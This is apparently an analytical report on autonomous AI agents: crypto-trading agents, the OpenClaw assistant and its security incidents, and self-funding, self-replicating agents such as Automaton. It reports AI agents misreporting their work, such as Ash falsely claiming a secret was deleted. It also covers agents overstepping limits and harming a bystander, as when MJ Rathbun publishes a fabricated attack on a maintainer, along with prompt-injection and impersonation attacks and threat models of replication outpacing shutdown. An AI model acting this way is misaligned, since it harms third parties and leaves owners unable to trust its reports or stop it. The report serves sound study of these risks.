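At any time, the makers could shut down the one machine that ran TEE_HEE, and after seven days the enclave would reveal the account passwords to them. They also relied on an outside company, OpenRouter, to pass requests to the language model. TEE_HEE had a more convincing claim to act without human approval than any other agent of its period, but it controlled only one social media account and one wallet. Nous says the experiment has no affiliation with any token, which means the makers paid for it themselves.

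*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", an agent's ability to work things out for itself, from "execution autonomy", its ability to keep running when somebody wants to stop it. A wallet provides neither. Enclaves can add some execution autonomy, but an agent in an enclave still needs electricity and a model. One developer told Hu and colleagues that most current agents collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services.

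Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents, most of them developers or founders, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. The main motive they found for giving up the keys to an agent was distrust of other people. Coin projects have a long history of founders who promote a coin, sell their share at the peak price and disappear. If the agent holds the keys, one interviewee said, "it won't be dumped". Others mentioned censorship, privacy and the power of large companies. One liked that an agent could carry out a group's decisions without anyone having to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

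Most of these interviewees have something to sell, and the researchers found several through referrals from earlier ones, so they are unlikely to represent everyone who launches a coin. Some founders surely just want money. But the motive the interviewees describe is a real problem for Grace's argument that buyers will avoid agents they cannot control. A coin buyer would not control the agent anyway; only its maker might. The buyer's biggest worry may be that the maker will run off with the money, which would make an agent beyond human control a safer purchase.

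The argument is sound for theft, but giving up the keys doesn't protect against an agent's stupid mistakes, and it leaves the maker unable to step in and prevent them. One interviewee said that a kill switch inside an enclave is very difficult unless somebody builds it in from the start, and that it is hard to prove an agent has been shut down permanently. TEE_HEE's makers evidently saw the danger, because they kept a way to regain access.

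### Losses, and what they did to demand

Noda's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident*, a company blog post, reports that in 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $441,000 to a stranger who had asked for $310, over 1,400 times the request. If that figure values the tokens at their quoted price, the stranger would probably have received much less by selling them all, because a large sale of a thinly traded coin pushes its price down.

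Whatever the exact sum, neither an approval step nor a wallet spending cap, an easy and familiar precaution, prevented the transfer. The agent therefore had more freedom over money than Truth Terminal ever did. It got that freedom a year or more after the prices of agent coins had peaked, so some people still wanted to give an agent a large wallet after the crash.

The crash did far more damage than this mistake. Hu and colleagues cite a value of $10 billion for the whole sector in December 2024. Yu and colleagues, who count only agents that invest or give investment advice, report a combined peak of over $3 billion. They say that agent coins as a group lost 88% to 99% of their value between January and mid-2025. A fall of that size would reduce the $10 billion to between $100 million and $1.2 billion. By the end of February 2026, the 925,323 wallets that had held coins in 11 projects were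 down a combined $191.7 million, after paper gains of at least $2.4 billion at the peak.

Those losses fell very unevenly. About 62% of the wallets lost money and 28% made some. The top 1% of the winners, 2,590 wallets, took 81% of all the gains, or $1.81 billion. Truth Terminal was one of only two projects whose coin holders were still ahead as a group, by $24.1 million, although more of them had lost money than made it. The method probably exaggerates the number of losers because it can't distinguish gifts from purchases, so someone who received free coins that then fell in value is counted as having lost money.

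Agent coins fell 93% on average, while SOL, the main currency of the blockchain that most of them used, fell 54% from its peak to its lowest point. Traders seem to have left because a fashion had passed, rather than because particular agents had made bad decisions. The coins all peaked within a few weeks of each other, whatever their agents were doing, and other memecoins fell over the same period. If traders had been reacting to particular agents' decisions, the collapses would have been more spread out.

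Continued use is harder to measure. Virtuals' figure of 17,000 agents is a running total of launches, so it doesn't show how many still work. The agent aixbt, which posts investment tips on X, had 421,080 coin holders in November 2025 and $3,393 under management, less than a cent per holder. A coin left in a wallet, like a GitHub star, may only show that someone was once interested.

Losses probably discourage these users less than they would discourage a company, partly because the typical loss was small. The median holder of ai16z's coin lost $3.93, and the median holder of GOAT lost one cent. The median loss was under $30 in all 11 projects. A few people lost fortunes, but most lost too little to have much reason to change their habits. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that crypto users treat the money they put into an agent as "fun tokens" and don't much care if they lose it.

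The second is that agents cost little to run compared with even the money left after a boom. An agent that posts every 30 minutes, as TEE_HEE did, makes 17,520 posts a year. At an assumed cost of one cent per post, that comes to about $175, so the $17,485 left under Truth Terminal's management would last about a century. Renting a dedicated machine at an assumed $2 an hour would use it up in about a year. A coin can therefore lose nearly all its value and still leave enough to keep a simple agent posting, provided that somebody will buy the coins and the agent's operator hasn't lost interest. Agents that do more cost more, and one meant to fund itself from its earnings could not count on a windfall like GOAT. Spore.fun's agents may be shut down while they still have savings, because the kill switch responds to the coin's price and not to whether the agent can pay for its server.

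## OpenClaw: from a hobby project to mass use

OpenClaw is a free program that connects a language model to its owner's files, accounts and chat apps. People install it because they want a personal assistant, whereas Truth Terminal and its imitators had many investors but few users.

OpenClaw's creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, had spent 13 years building a PDF software company. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he built the first prototype in an hour, and Binns (2026) calls the program a "weekend project". Steinberger published the code in November 2025 and renamed it several times, most publicly in January 2026, when Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" was too close to the name of its model, Claude. The program was Moltbot for three days and has been OpenClaw since 30 January.

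### How it runs and what it can reach

OpenClaw's core program, the gateway, runs on the owner's computer or a rented server. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examined the code as of February 2026, explains that the gateway connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The gateway can also operate a web browser and run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. The owner chooses the language model.

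Suppose the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking OpenClaw to find last year's tax return and email it to an accountant. The gateway passes the message to the model, along with several text files that contain the agent's personality, instructions and notes about its owner. The model replies with a command to search the disk. The gateway runs it and returns a list of matches, and the model picks a file and writes the command that attaches it to an email. The loop is much like Auto-GPT's in 2023, but here it handles someone's real tax return and email account.

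OpenClaw can also act when nobody has sent it a message. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a "heartbeat", in which the gateway prompts the model every 30 minutes to read a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. The agent can schedule tasks for particular times and edit its own instruction files, including the one that sets its personality. Owners who use a commercial model pay for all this activity. At an assumed two cents per request, the 1,440 heartbeats in a 30-day month would alone cost about $29.

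OpenClaw's default permissions were broad but not unlimited. Shapira and colleagues say that on a personal computer it could by default reach all the files, credentials and services on that machine. It evidently had some restrictions on commands and tools, because the researchers list removing them among their changes. The control page accepted connections only from the same computer unless the owner changed that setting.

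An ordinary OpenClaw installation had very wide scope. The owner's settings determined how much approval the agent needed, and it had no open-ended goal unless the owner gave it one. It was more like an assistant with its owner's email and bank login than an agent told to make money forever. Even so, a maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that for anyone who can't use a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

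### How many people use it

OpenClaw had 247,000 GitHub stars by 2 March 2026, 98 days after its release. It gained an average of about 2,500 a day, compared with Auto-GPT's long-run average of almost 200, but people can star a project without running it.

Security companies tried to count installations by scanning the internet for OpenClaw's control page. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked an increase from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Cruz soon reported a higher count for the security firm Bitsight in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) describes a report by another firm, SecurityScorecard, and longform.social gives that firm's figure as 135,000. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) cites a report of more than 220,000, and AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances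 Exposed Online* describes a public list with more entries than that.

Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* shows how much estimates of exposure depend on the method. It tested 1,487 machines that identified themselves as OpenClaw hosts, and an outsider could open the control page on only 88.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 247,000 on 2 March 2026 | Accounts that bookmarked or liked the code |
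| Modat | 88 on 28 January | Self-announcing machines with a reachable control page |
| Censys | 21,639 on 31 January | Web pages with the control page's title |
| Cruz | Over 30,000, 27 January to 8 February | Exposed installations seen over 13 days |
| SecurityScorecard, as reported by longform.social | 135,000 in February | Exposed installations |
| AI Insight Log | 250,586 | Entries on a public list of exposed installations |
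| Moltbook | 2.6 million in its first weeks | Registered accounts |

None of these figures is a count of autonomous agents. The scans find control pages that owners have put on the open internet, against the documentation's advice. They miss everyone who followed that advice, and they can include test servers that nobody uses. They also don't distinguish an agent that runs unattended all day from one that only reports the weather when asked.

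Estimates conflict on how many installations were open to strangers. Censys found that most of the installations it could see required a token, a kind of password. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites a press report that 63% had no authentication. The two findings can't both describe the same set of machines, but they may come from different weeks or use different definitions.

The trend after February is equally unclear. longform.social reports that Censys counted 63,070 live installations on 31 March. That is nearly three times Censys' own January count, although Censys may have changed its method in between. longform.social calls the March figure a fall of about 53% from SecurityScorecard's 135,000, but the two companies use different methods. It points out more convincingly that closing a port hides an installation from scanners without changing what the agent can do.

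The Moltbook figure of 2.6 million registered agents, reported by Shapira and colleagues, is the least trustworthy. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents modelled on Reddit, in late January 2026. Anyone with an unverified account on X could join, and nothing guaranteed that an account was run by an agent. A Tsinghua University study, cited in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as agents.

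The latest figure is 4.7 million downloads in a single week, reported in ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), a secondhand summary from late August. The title refers to 4.7 million people, but a single server that downloads a fresh copy every day adds seven to the weekly count.

There seems to be no reliable count of active users. The best evidence of real people comes from smaller figures. Willison (2026) reports 600 contributors to the code in under three months. BabyAGI, by comparison, had two. Vindobona's *From Vienna to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports over 12,000 active members in the project's Discord group and more than 1,000 people at an event in San Francisco. Tens of thousands of installations is a safe minimum, and the true number is probably several times higher. The share that ran without supervision is unknown.

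### Leaked keys and malicious skills

Many of the early security reports concerned credentials. BeyondMachines describes exposed installations that let strangers run commands without a password and stored the owner's keys for services such as OpenAI and Anthropic as plain text. Anyone who copied a key could use the service at the owner's expense.

Researchers also got agents to forward private email in under five minutes through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the model reads as part of its work. These findings show that theft was easy, but not how many owners lost anything.

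There is better evidence that criminals actually attacked OpenClaw's users through skills, the add-ons that teach it new tasks. The SANS Internet Storm Center links to a report by the security company Koi on 341 malicious skills, and Vindobona puts the number at over 400 by mid-February. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites research by the security company Trend Micro on skills that spread Atomic, a program that steals data from Apple computers.

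*Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* cites a finding that 26% of 31,000 skills, or about 8,000, contained exploitable vulnerabilities. Most of these are presumably honest mistakes by the skills' developers.

Owners had chosen to install the malicious skills, so approval steps wouldn't have helped much. Limiting the agent's access would have helped, since a skill can't steal passwords that the agent can't reach. In nearly all these cases, the victim had personally installed OpenClaw and given it broad access.

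### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent harmed Scott Shambaugh, who had never installed OpenClaw. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. AI-written submissions had taken up so much of the maintainers' time that the project required a human who understood the code to vouch for each one. The agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement in response to a request that, according to Willison, was labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission.

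The agent then researched Shambaugh online, wrote an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and published it on its own website. The article presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects. The AI Incident Database has a full copy of Shambaugh's first account, which he wrote before he knew anything about the person running the agent.

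That person later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders, and blog frequently. After that, the operator's messages were usually five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication.

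The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" that should not stand down when it was right. The file also contained an instruction not to be an asshole, and it contained no instruction to harm anyone.

In a later post, also in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the piece without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, and its long articles appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and typed them. But the operator was anonymous and could have invented the whole account, including the personality file, and outsiders could see only the agent's activity on GitHub. As the victim, Shambaugh was not neutral, but he set out the evidence against his own view,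 and his 75% estimate seems about right.

If the operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun had no approval step and an open-ended goal, since scientific software will never run out of bugs. Its scope was narrower, because the operator ran it on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. These precautions protected the operator but not Shambaugh, which illustrates Grace's concession that the market will supply too much agency when some of the side effects fall on other people.

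The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared. The agent became inactive on GitHub around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. The incident did far less damage than Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer, but it harmed a bystander.

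Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his OpenClaw agent to explore websites made for agents, and later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening potential matches.

### Two weeks of trying to break the agents

Shapira and colleagues tested OpenClaw more systematically in February 2026. They set up six agents on rented virtual machines and gave them email accounts, file storage and access to Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

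The researchers let the agents run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights. They also let people other than the owner message the agents, although OpenClaw's security advice warns against giving untrusted people that kind of access. The study therefore tested an unusually permissive setup, though MJ Rathbun's operator also let that agent deal with strangers.

Most of the failures happened because an agent obeyed the wrong person. A researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash claimed to be in a hurry and got it to hand over 124 email records, then the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but then sent the researcher the entire email that contained it.

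In another test, a researcher changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the trick in the channel they had already been using, because the researcher's account ID had not changed. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

In the study's best-known failure, a researcher told Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup and did so after the researcher confirmed. It then reported that the secret was gone, but it had only cut off its own access to email, and the message was still on the email company's server.

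The owner wrote, "You broke my toy." Ash had asked for approval but got it from someone who had no right to give it. The false report may be the worse problem, because an owner who relied on such reports wouldn't know anything had gone wrong.

Other failures wasted resources. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the job was complete. Ten emails with large attachments took down the email server. A researcher told two agents to answer each other, and they kept going for about an hour before stopping by themselves.

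In an earlier scare, an owner shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, then learned that a human had been prompting the agents every few messages. The incident shows that logs can make agents look more autonomous than they are.

The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One refused over 14 versions of a request that used fake system commands and similar tricks, and Ash would not forge an email's sender even when the researcher presented it as a harmless exercise. The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how often they happen, so its case studies can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

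The agents rarely used their heartbeats or scheduled tasks to pursue anything independently, which got less attention but is the paper's most relevant finding for the argument about the niche. Even after its owner told it to act autonomously, Ash kept asking for detailed instructions. Getting it to check its email and reply when appropriate took several days of corrections, because at first it answered the same messages repeatedly. Scheduled tasks often failed altogether until an OpenClaw update on 10 February.

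Removing an agent's limits did not by itself make it independent. MJ Rathbun's operator also had to order the agent to schedule its own work, and had to refuse to answer its questions.

### Bans, fixes and imitations

In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology centres offered support to companies building on it. Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw, and tportal's *Tvorac OpenClawa dolazi u OpenAI kako bi pokrenuo novu generaciju AI agenata* reports that the search company Baidu planned to offer OpenClaw inside its main phone app.

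In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May the company was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop product based on it. Microsoft's early alarm did not lead it to reject OpenClaw for good, though an internal test is far from a release, and the company may well add limits before selling anything.

OpenAI moved fastest, and in mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining the company. According to tportal, chief executive Sam Altman assigned him to work on the next generation of personal agents and expected the results to become central to OpenAI's products. OpenClaw passed to a nonprofit foundation, which Vindobona says OpenAI largely sponsors.

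Users still pay for the models they connect, but a mainstream company now helps pay for the software's upkeep, so OpenClaw's survival after February doesn't show that the niche alone can sustain such a project. OpenClaw is stronger evidence that a hobby project can influence a leading company, because it has a dated, public connection to one's plans. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI have no comparable connection. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* says that commercial agents frequently take ideas or code from open-source projects like OpenClaw.

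OpenAI wanted Steinberger to work on personal assistants, and nothing so far suggests that it wanted to copy OpenClaw's lack of limits. It would probably have built such assistants without him, though more slowly.

Like the AutoGPT company, OpenClaw's commercial imitators needed cautious customers and offered them more control. AI.com, whose founder Kris Marszalek had paid $70 million for the web address, ran a Super Bowl commercial and promised an easy version of OpenClaw with tighter security. Willison thought it looked like vaporware, since customers could only reserve a name so far. NanoClaw, an alternative aimed at businesses, runs its agents in containers, sealed-off environments with restricted access to files and networks.

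The free version changed less. After the reports of malicious skills, the project partnered with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation easier and let several people share a session. But the sandbox, which isolates risky code from the rest of the computer, was still off by default. OpenClaw stored passwords and keys unencrypted, and shared sessions did not firmly isolate files or the network.

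OpenClaw therefore kept most of its broad access through nine months of growth, while the stricter limits came from competitors and from institutions that restricted its use. The likely reason is convenience, since an assistant is much less useful if it can't open its owner's email. Grace's expectation that buyers will avoid uncontrollable agents holds up better for the agents' goals than for the scope of their access. Most OpenClaw users seem to have wanted help with errands, not an agent with its own goals, but a great many were willing to grant broad access to get that help.

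## Conway's Automaton and agents meant to pay for themselves

OpenClaw's users pay for the models their assistants run on, so an assistant usually lasts only as long as its owner is willing to pay. An agent that earned more than it cost to run could continue after its owner lost interest, and a few enthusiasts without much money could start agents that ran for years.

Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced in February 2026 that he had built an AI agent meant to pay for itself, called Automaton. Bankless, a crypto publication, quotes his claim to have made "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". The name refers to automata, or self-operating machines. The project is also partly inspired by the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns on a grid grow and change under a few simple rules.

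### How Automaton works

According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's public description, a user gives the agent a name and a "genesis prompt", its first instruction. The program then creates a crypto wallet and runs the usual loop, adding the current balance to the language model's input on each turn. The agent can run shell commands, edit files, register web addresses, call other models and send payments. Between turns, a separate process checks the balance and runs scheduled tasks.

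The agent buys its computing from Conway Cloud, Wen's service, which rents out virtual machines and access to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Conway Cloud accepts stablecoins, digital currencies that track the dollar, and doesn't require a human to open an account. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, traces the payment method, x402, to "payment required", a 28-year-old web status code that hardly anyone used. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that tiny web payments failed because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can decide much faster, or its owner can set a policy in advance.

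The agent's balance determines how it runs.

| Tier | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and runs frequent scheduled checks |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, slows the checks and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Uses the model as little as possible while looking for income |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

Users can also add money with a command, so an agent with no income survives as long as somebody keeps funding it. An Automaton that does well can copy itself by setting up a new virtual machine, putting money in the copy's wallet, writing its genesis prompt and starting it.

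Every Automaton comes with a "constitution" of three laws in order of priority. The agent must never harm anyone, including by committing fraud or breaking into other systems, even if it would otherwise run out of money. It must support itself through honest work that people choose to pay for. It must not deceive anyone about what it is, though it may keep its strategy secret from strangers. The agent can rewrite its own code while running, but the software blocks changes to the constitution, limits how often the agent can modify itself and records every change for its creator to inspect.

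These limits are weaker than they sound. Blocking edits to a text file doesn't make a language model follow the text. Anyone can also copy the code and delete the laws before starting an agent. And in the project's description, an agent that is nearly out of money is "seeking any path to revenue", while the constitution forbids some of the easiest paths, such as spam. According to TBPN Digest, Wen thinks it is safer to build such agents in public, where people can watch how they develop, than to let others build them in private.

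Wen designed Automaton to have all three properties of autonomy. Nobody approves its individual actions, its goal of staying in business has no end point, and it has its own machine and money, with no list restricting what it may do. Truth Terminal had only the open-ended goal, and MJ Rathbun's operator at least confined that agent to separate accounts.

### How many ran and what they earned

Wen said in the interview, published the day after his announcement, that thousands of Automatons were checking GitHub for new versions. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*, reports that over 18,000 agents were registered within days, but gives no source. A registered agent may never have done anything, and one person can register many. Nancy also reports about 1,000 GitHub stars, and SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* listed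 4,524 when the project was three months old.

No one, including Wen, appears to have published how many Automatons survived or how much they earned as a group. Wen was vague about which strategies worked, saying that agents with a profitable method keep quiet about it, as human traders do. That may be true of some agents, but it would also be a convenient answer if none had made a profit. Adding up deposits into the agents' wallets wouldn't show whether they made a profit, because an owner's top-up can look like a customer's payment.

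It is also unclear who was paying for the agents. Wen said he had maxed out his credit cards buying server credits, $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes. He may have been subsidising them, or buying capacity that they then paid him for. Traders launched a coin named after the project, and its value briefly passed $11 million. The coin's backers claimed that part of the trading fees went to Wen, so speculation in it may have helped fund Automaton.

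The few accounts of individual agents are discouraging. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by vmxd, describes a 14-day run of an unnamed project whose sales pitch matches Automaton's. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on its model and earned nothing. It wrote proposals that nobody had requested, under goals such as "Create live proposal batch #265", and drafted messages to customers who didn't exist. vmxd admired the code but thought the developers had solved only the easy half of the problem, which was letting a program send payments by itself, and not the harder half of finding customers to pay it.

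Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* is presented as a first-person report by an agent called Fortune Cat, which had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 left. The agent had started 371 short-lived worker agents, roughly one every 37 minutes, and none was still running. The report lists ways of making money that "actually work" but gives no income figures. One is writing articles for tips, and the report ends with a request for a tip. Nothing in it proves that an agent wrote it or that the figures are real.

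Similar projects have done little better. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and left them alone. Five ran out of money, and the sixth, Sami, was still running. The agent's own accounts give little support for calling it "self-employed". *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, attributes the entire $50 to one job, building a bot for a client in the second week.

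Sami had a budget of $30 a day. At that rate, the original $600 and the $50 it earned would have lasted less than 22 days, so if the figures represent real money, someone must have supplied about $1,720 more by day 79. The $2,370 total is exactly 79 times $30, so it looks like the daily budget multiplied by the number of days rather than a record of actual spending. According to sami openlife's report on the first week, 85% of the budget went on waking the agent every five minutes to check for tasks when there were none.

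Build or die, a commercial platform, rents out agents that stop when their deposit runs out. Product Hunt's *build or die* lists 13 dead agents out of more than 20 launched, one of which had been spending $11 a day on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The platform's *The Graveyard* later listed 66 dead agents, but calculating a survival rate would also require the number still running. The 66 include some agents that users shut down themselves and a test bot that wrote the date to a file and read it back for 60 cycles.

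None of these accounts documents an agent that covered its costs. However, they all come from hobbyists or from companies with something to promote, and the owner of a profitable agent would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues set out what a self-funding agent has to achieve. Over some chosen period, such as a week, its expected revenue must be at least as high as its operating cost:

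E(*R*) ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

- E(*R*) is expected revenue, the average over good and bad luck.
- *C*(inference) is the cost of running the language model.
- *C*(tools) is the cost of outside tools and paid online services.
- *C*(cloud) is the cost of renting a server and storage.
- *C*(transactions) is the fees for cryptocurrency payments.
- *C*(retries) is the money wasted on failed attempts.

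An agent can meet this condition and still run out of money. Suppose it costs $24 a day to run and has an even chance each day of earning $48 or nothing. It breaks even on average, but its balance moves up or down by $24 at random and always reaches zero eventually. If good days come 55% of the time, the agent makes an average profit of $2.40 a day, and its chance of ever running out is (0.45/0.55)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of days' costs it has saved at the start. That chance is 82% with one day's savings, 37% with five and 13% with ten. Even a modestly profitable agent therefore needs a reserve or a sponsor willing to cover its losses.

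Two figures in the paper make self-funding look close. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model, the one Fortune Cat used, can run for about $1 an hour, or $168 for a full week. Someone named Benavides reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. That is about $32 more than the cost of running M2.5 for a week.

This is weak evidence, mainly because the two figures describe different systems. Nobody has reported running Benavides's agent at MiniMax's price. The $1 also seems to cover only the model, so the server, tools, payment fees and failed attempts would have to come out of the remaining $32. If the agent repeated a fifth of its work, that alone would cost $33.60. The income is self-reported and covers a single week, and people are more likely to post about a good week than a bad one. It works out to 10 cents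 a post or less, and the platform could stop paying if it objected to thousands of automated articles.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an agent doesn't have to run all week. At $1 an hour, 40 hours of work would cost $40. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow kind of work, or only some of the time. But they accept that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions, and that researchers lack good tests that measure income and costs together.

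### Tests of paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5%, or one project in 40, for the agent Manus. If a project pays $200 and the client pays only for acceptable work, the agent's expected revenue is $5 per attempt, so each attempt has to cost less than $5 in total. The agent would also have to find new clients to replace those it had failed.

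The score probably understates what an agent could earn, since a sensible owner would choose jobs that agents do well, such as small programming tasks. It also dates from 2025, shortly before Automaton, and models have improved quickly since then, so it doesn't describe the agents of late 2026.

In 2025, Anthropic tried a more direct test called Project Vend, in which its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing stock and setting prices. The shop lost money, partly because Claude let customers talk it into discounts and sold some goods below cost. A second phase with newer models went better. But Claude had advantages that an Automaton lacks, including a building full of curious customers and people to restock the shelves. A shop can also profit on its goods without earning enough to cover the cost of the model that runs it.

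### Copying faster than shutdown

Qu and colleagues' other condition concerns groups of agents. A population that copies itself can outlive any single member if

*λ*(spawn) > *λ*(takedown)

where *λ*(spawn) is the rate at which working copies start and *λ*(takedown) is the rate at which somebody shuts them down. If each of 100 agents has a 5% chance per day of starting a copy and a 4% chance of being shut down, the population doubles in about ten weeks. Raise the shutdown rate to 6%, and it halves in about the same time. Hosting companies therefore don't need to catch every agent quickly. They need to catch them slightly faster than they multiply.

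Copying also depends on earnings. If an agent earns $32 a week after expenses and a copy needs $600 to start, as much as Sami received, the agent has to save for 131 days. If a copy needs only $20, the agent has to save for between four and five days. Agents that run out of money disappear just like those a host removes, so the condition should count bankruptcies along with takedowns.

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, tested how income and self-replication interact. The servers in their system, EternalSeedBox, follow fixed rules, and no language model makes the decisions, so the system isn't an AI agent. Each server shares freely licensed videos, holds a Bitcoin wallet, and checks its finances every 12 hours.

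1. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its money to the richest server it can find and lets its lease expire.
2. If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
3. If it could pay for a new server and still have enough for about 90 days, it starts one and gives it 40% of the Bitcoin that remains.

The researchers ran the real code on simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. Each new server added to the rent, so copying made the money run out sooner. With simulated income, the fleet kept 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days while adding 268 and losing 190, showing that a fleet can survive the loss of most of its servers. But the simulation supplied the income, so the experiment is no evidence that customers would.

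Each new server also inherited a "caution" setting, with a small random change, that determined how much money it had to keep in reserve before copying itself. Less cautious servers copied themselves faster while money was coming in, so selection favoured them. The researchers had expected cautious servers to survive better when income paused, but those servers did not. This is a small example of the process Hendrycks describes, although these servers became less cautious only about keeping enough money for rent.

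In 2024, METR analyzed "rogue replication", a more alarming version in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, acquire hardware and multiply. METR found no decisive barrier that would stop sufficiently capable agents from doing this, though at the time the finding was about future models.

Models have since become much better at the necessary tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, showing that measured self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Its figures come from controlled evaluations, so they don't mean that an agent would succeed 60% of the time on the open internet, where hosting companies check customers and may notice strange behaviour. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites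 work by Black and colleagues, who found that models could rent cloud servers and write self-propagating programs but struggled particularly with identity checks and could not complete the whole process.

Conway Cloud removes that obstacle by renting servers to software with a funded wallet. An Automaton also copies only a program much smaller than its language model, and the copy pays for access to the same models. This makes copying far easier, but every copy still depends on Conway Cloud and the companies that supply the models.

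### The four levels

Qu and colleagues combine the two conditions into a scale with four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control its own money and cover its costs | Its host shuts it down, whatever its balance |
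| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on other machines and pass on its memory and keys | Takedowns outpace new copies |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code and strategy as conditions change | No single company or administrator |

Automaton's design includes features from every level, such as a wallet, copying and self-modification. But an agent reaches Level 2 only by covering its costs, and none of the documented agents did. They were Level 1 agents with wallets that people had funded. Even a profitable Automaton would stay at Level 2 if all its copies ran on Conway Cloud.

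### What a wallet doesn't provide

A wallet lets an agent pay for things without a human approving each payment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, by researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3) and others, calls this automation and warns against confusing it with autonomy, since whoever runs the server or the model can still shut the agent down. Ordinary financial services can also offer automated payment, so it doesn't require cryptocurrency.

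An agent's money may also be less secure than its makers suggest. Qu and colleagues argue that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the network level. But Automatons pay in stablecoins, and the IC3 researchers point out that the main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their coins and do so when authorities request it under sanctions. The agent would still have its wallet but couldn't spend the frozen coins.

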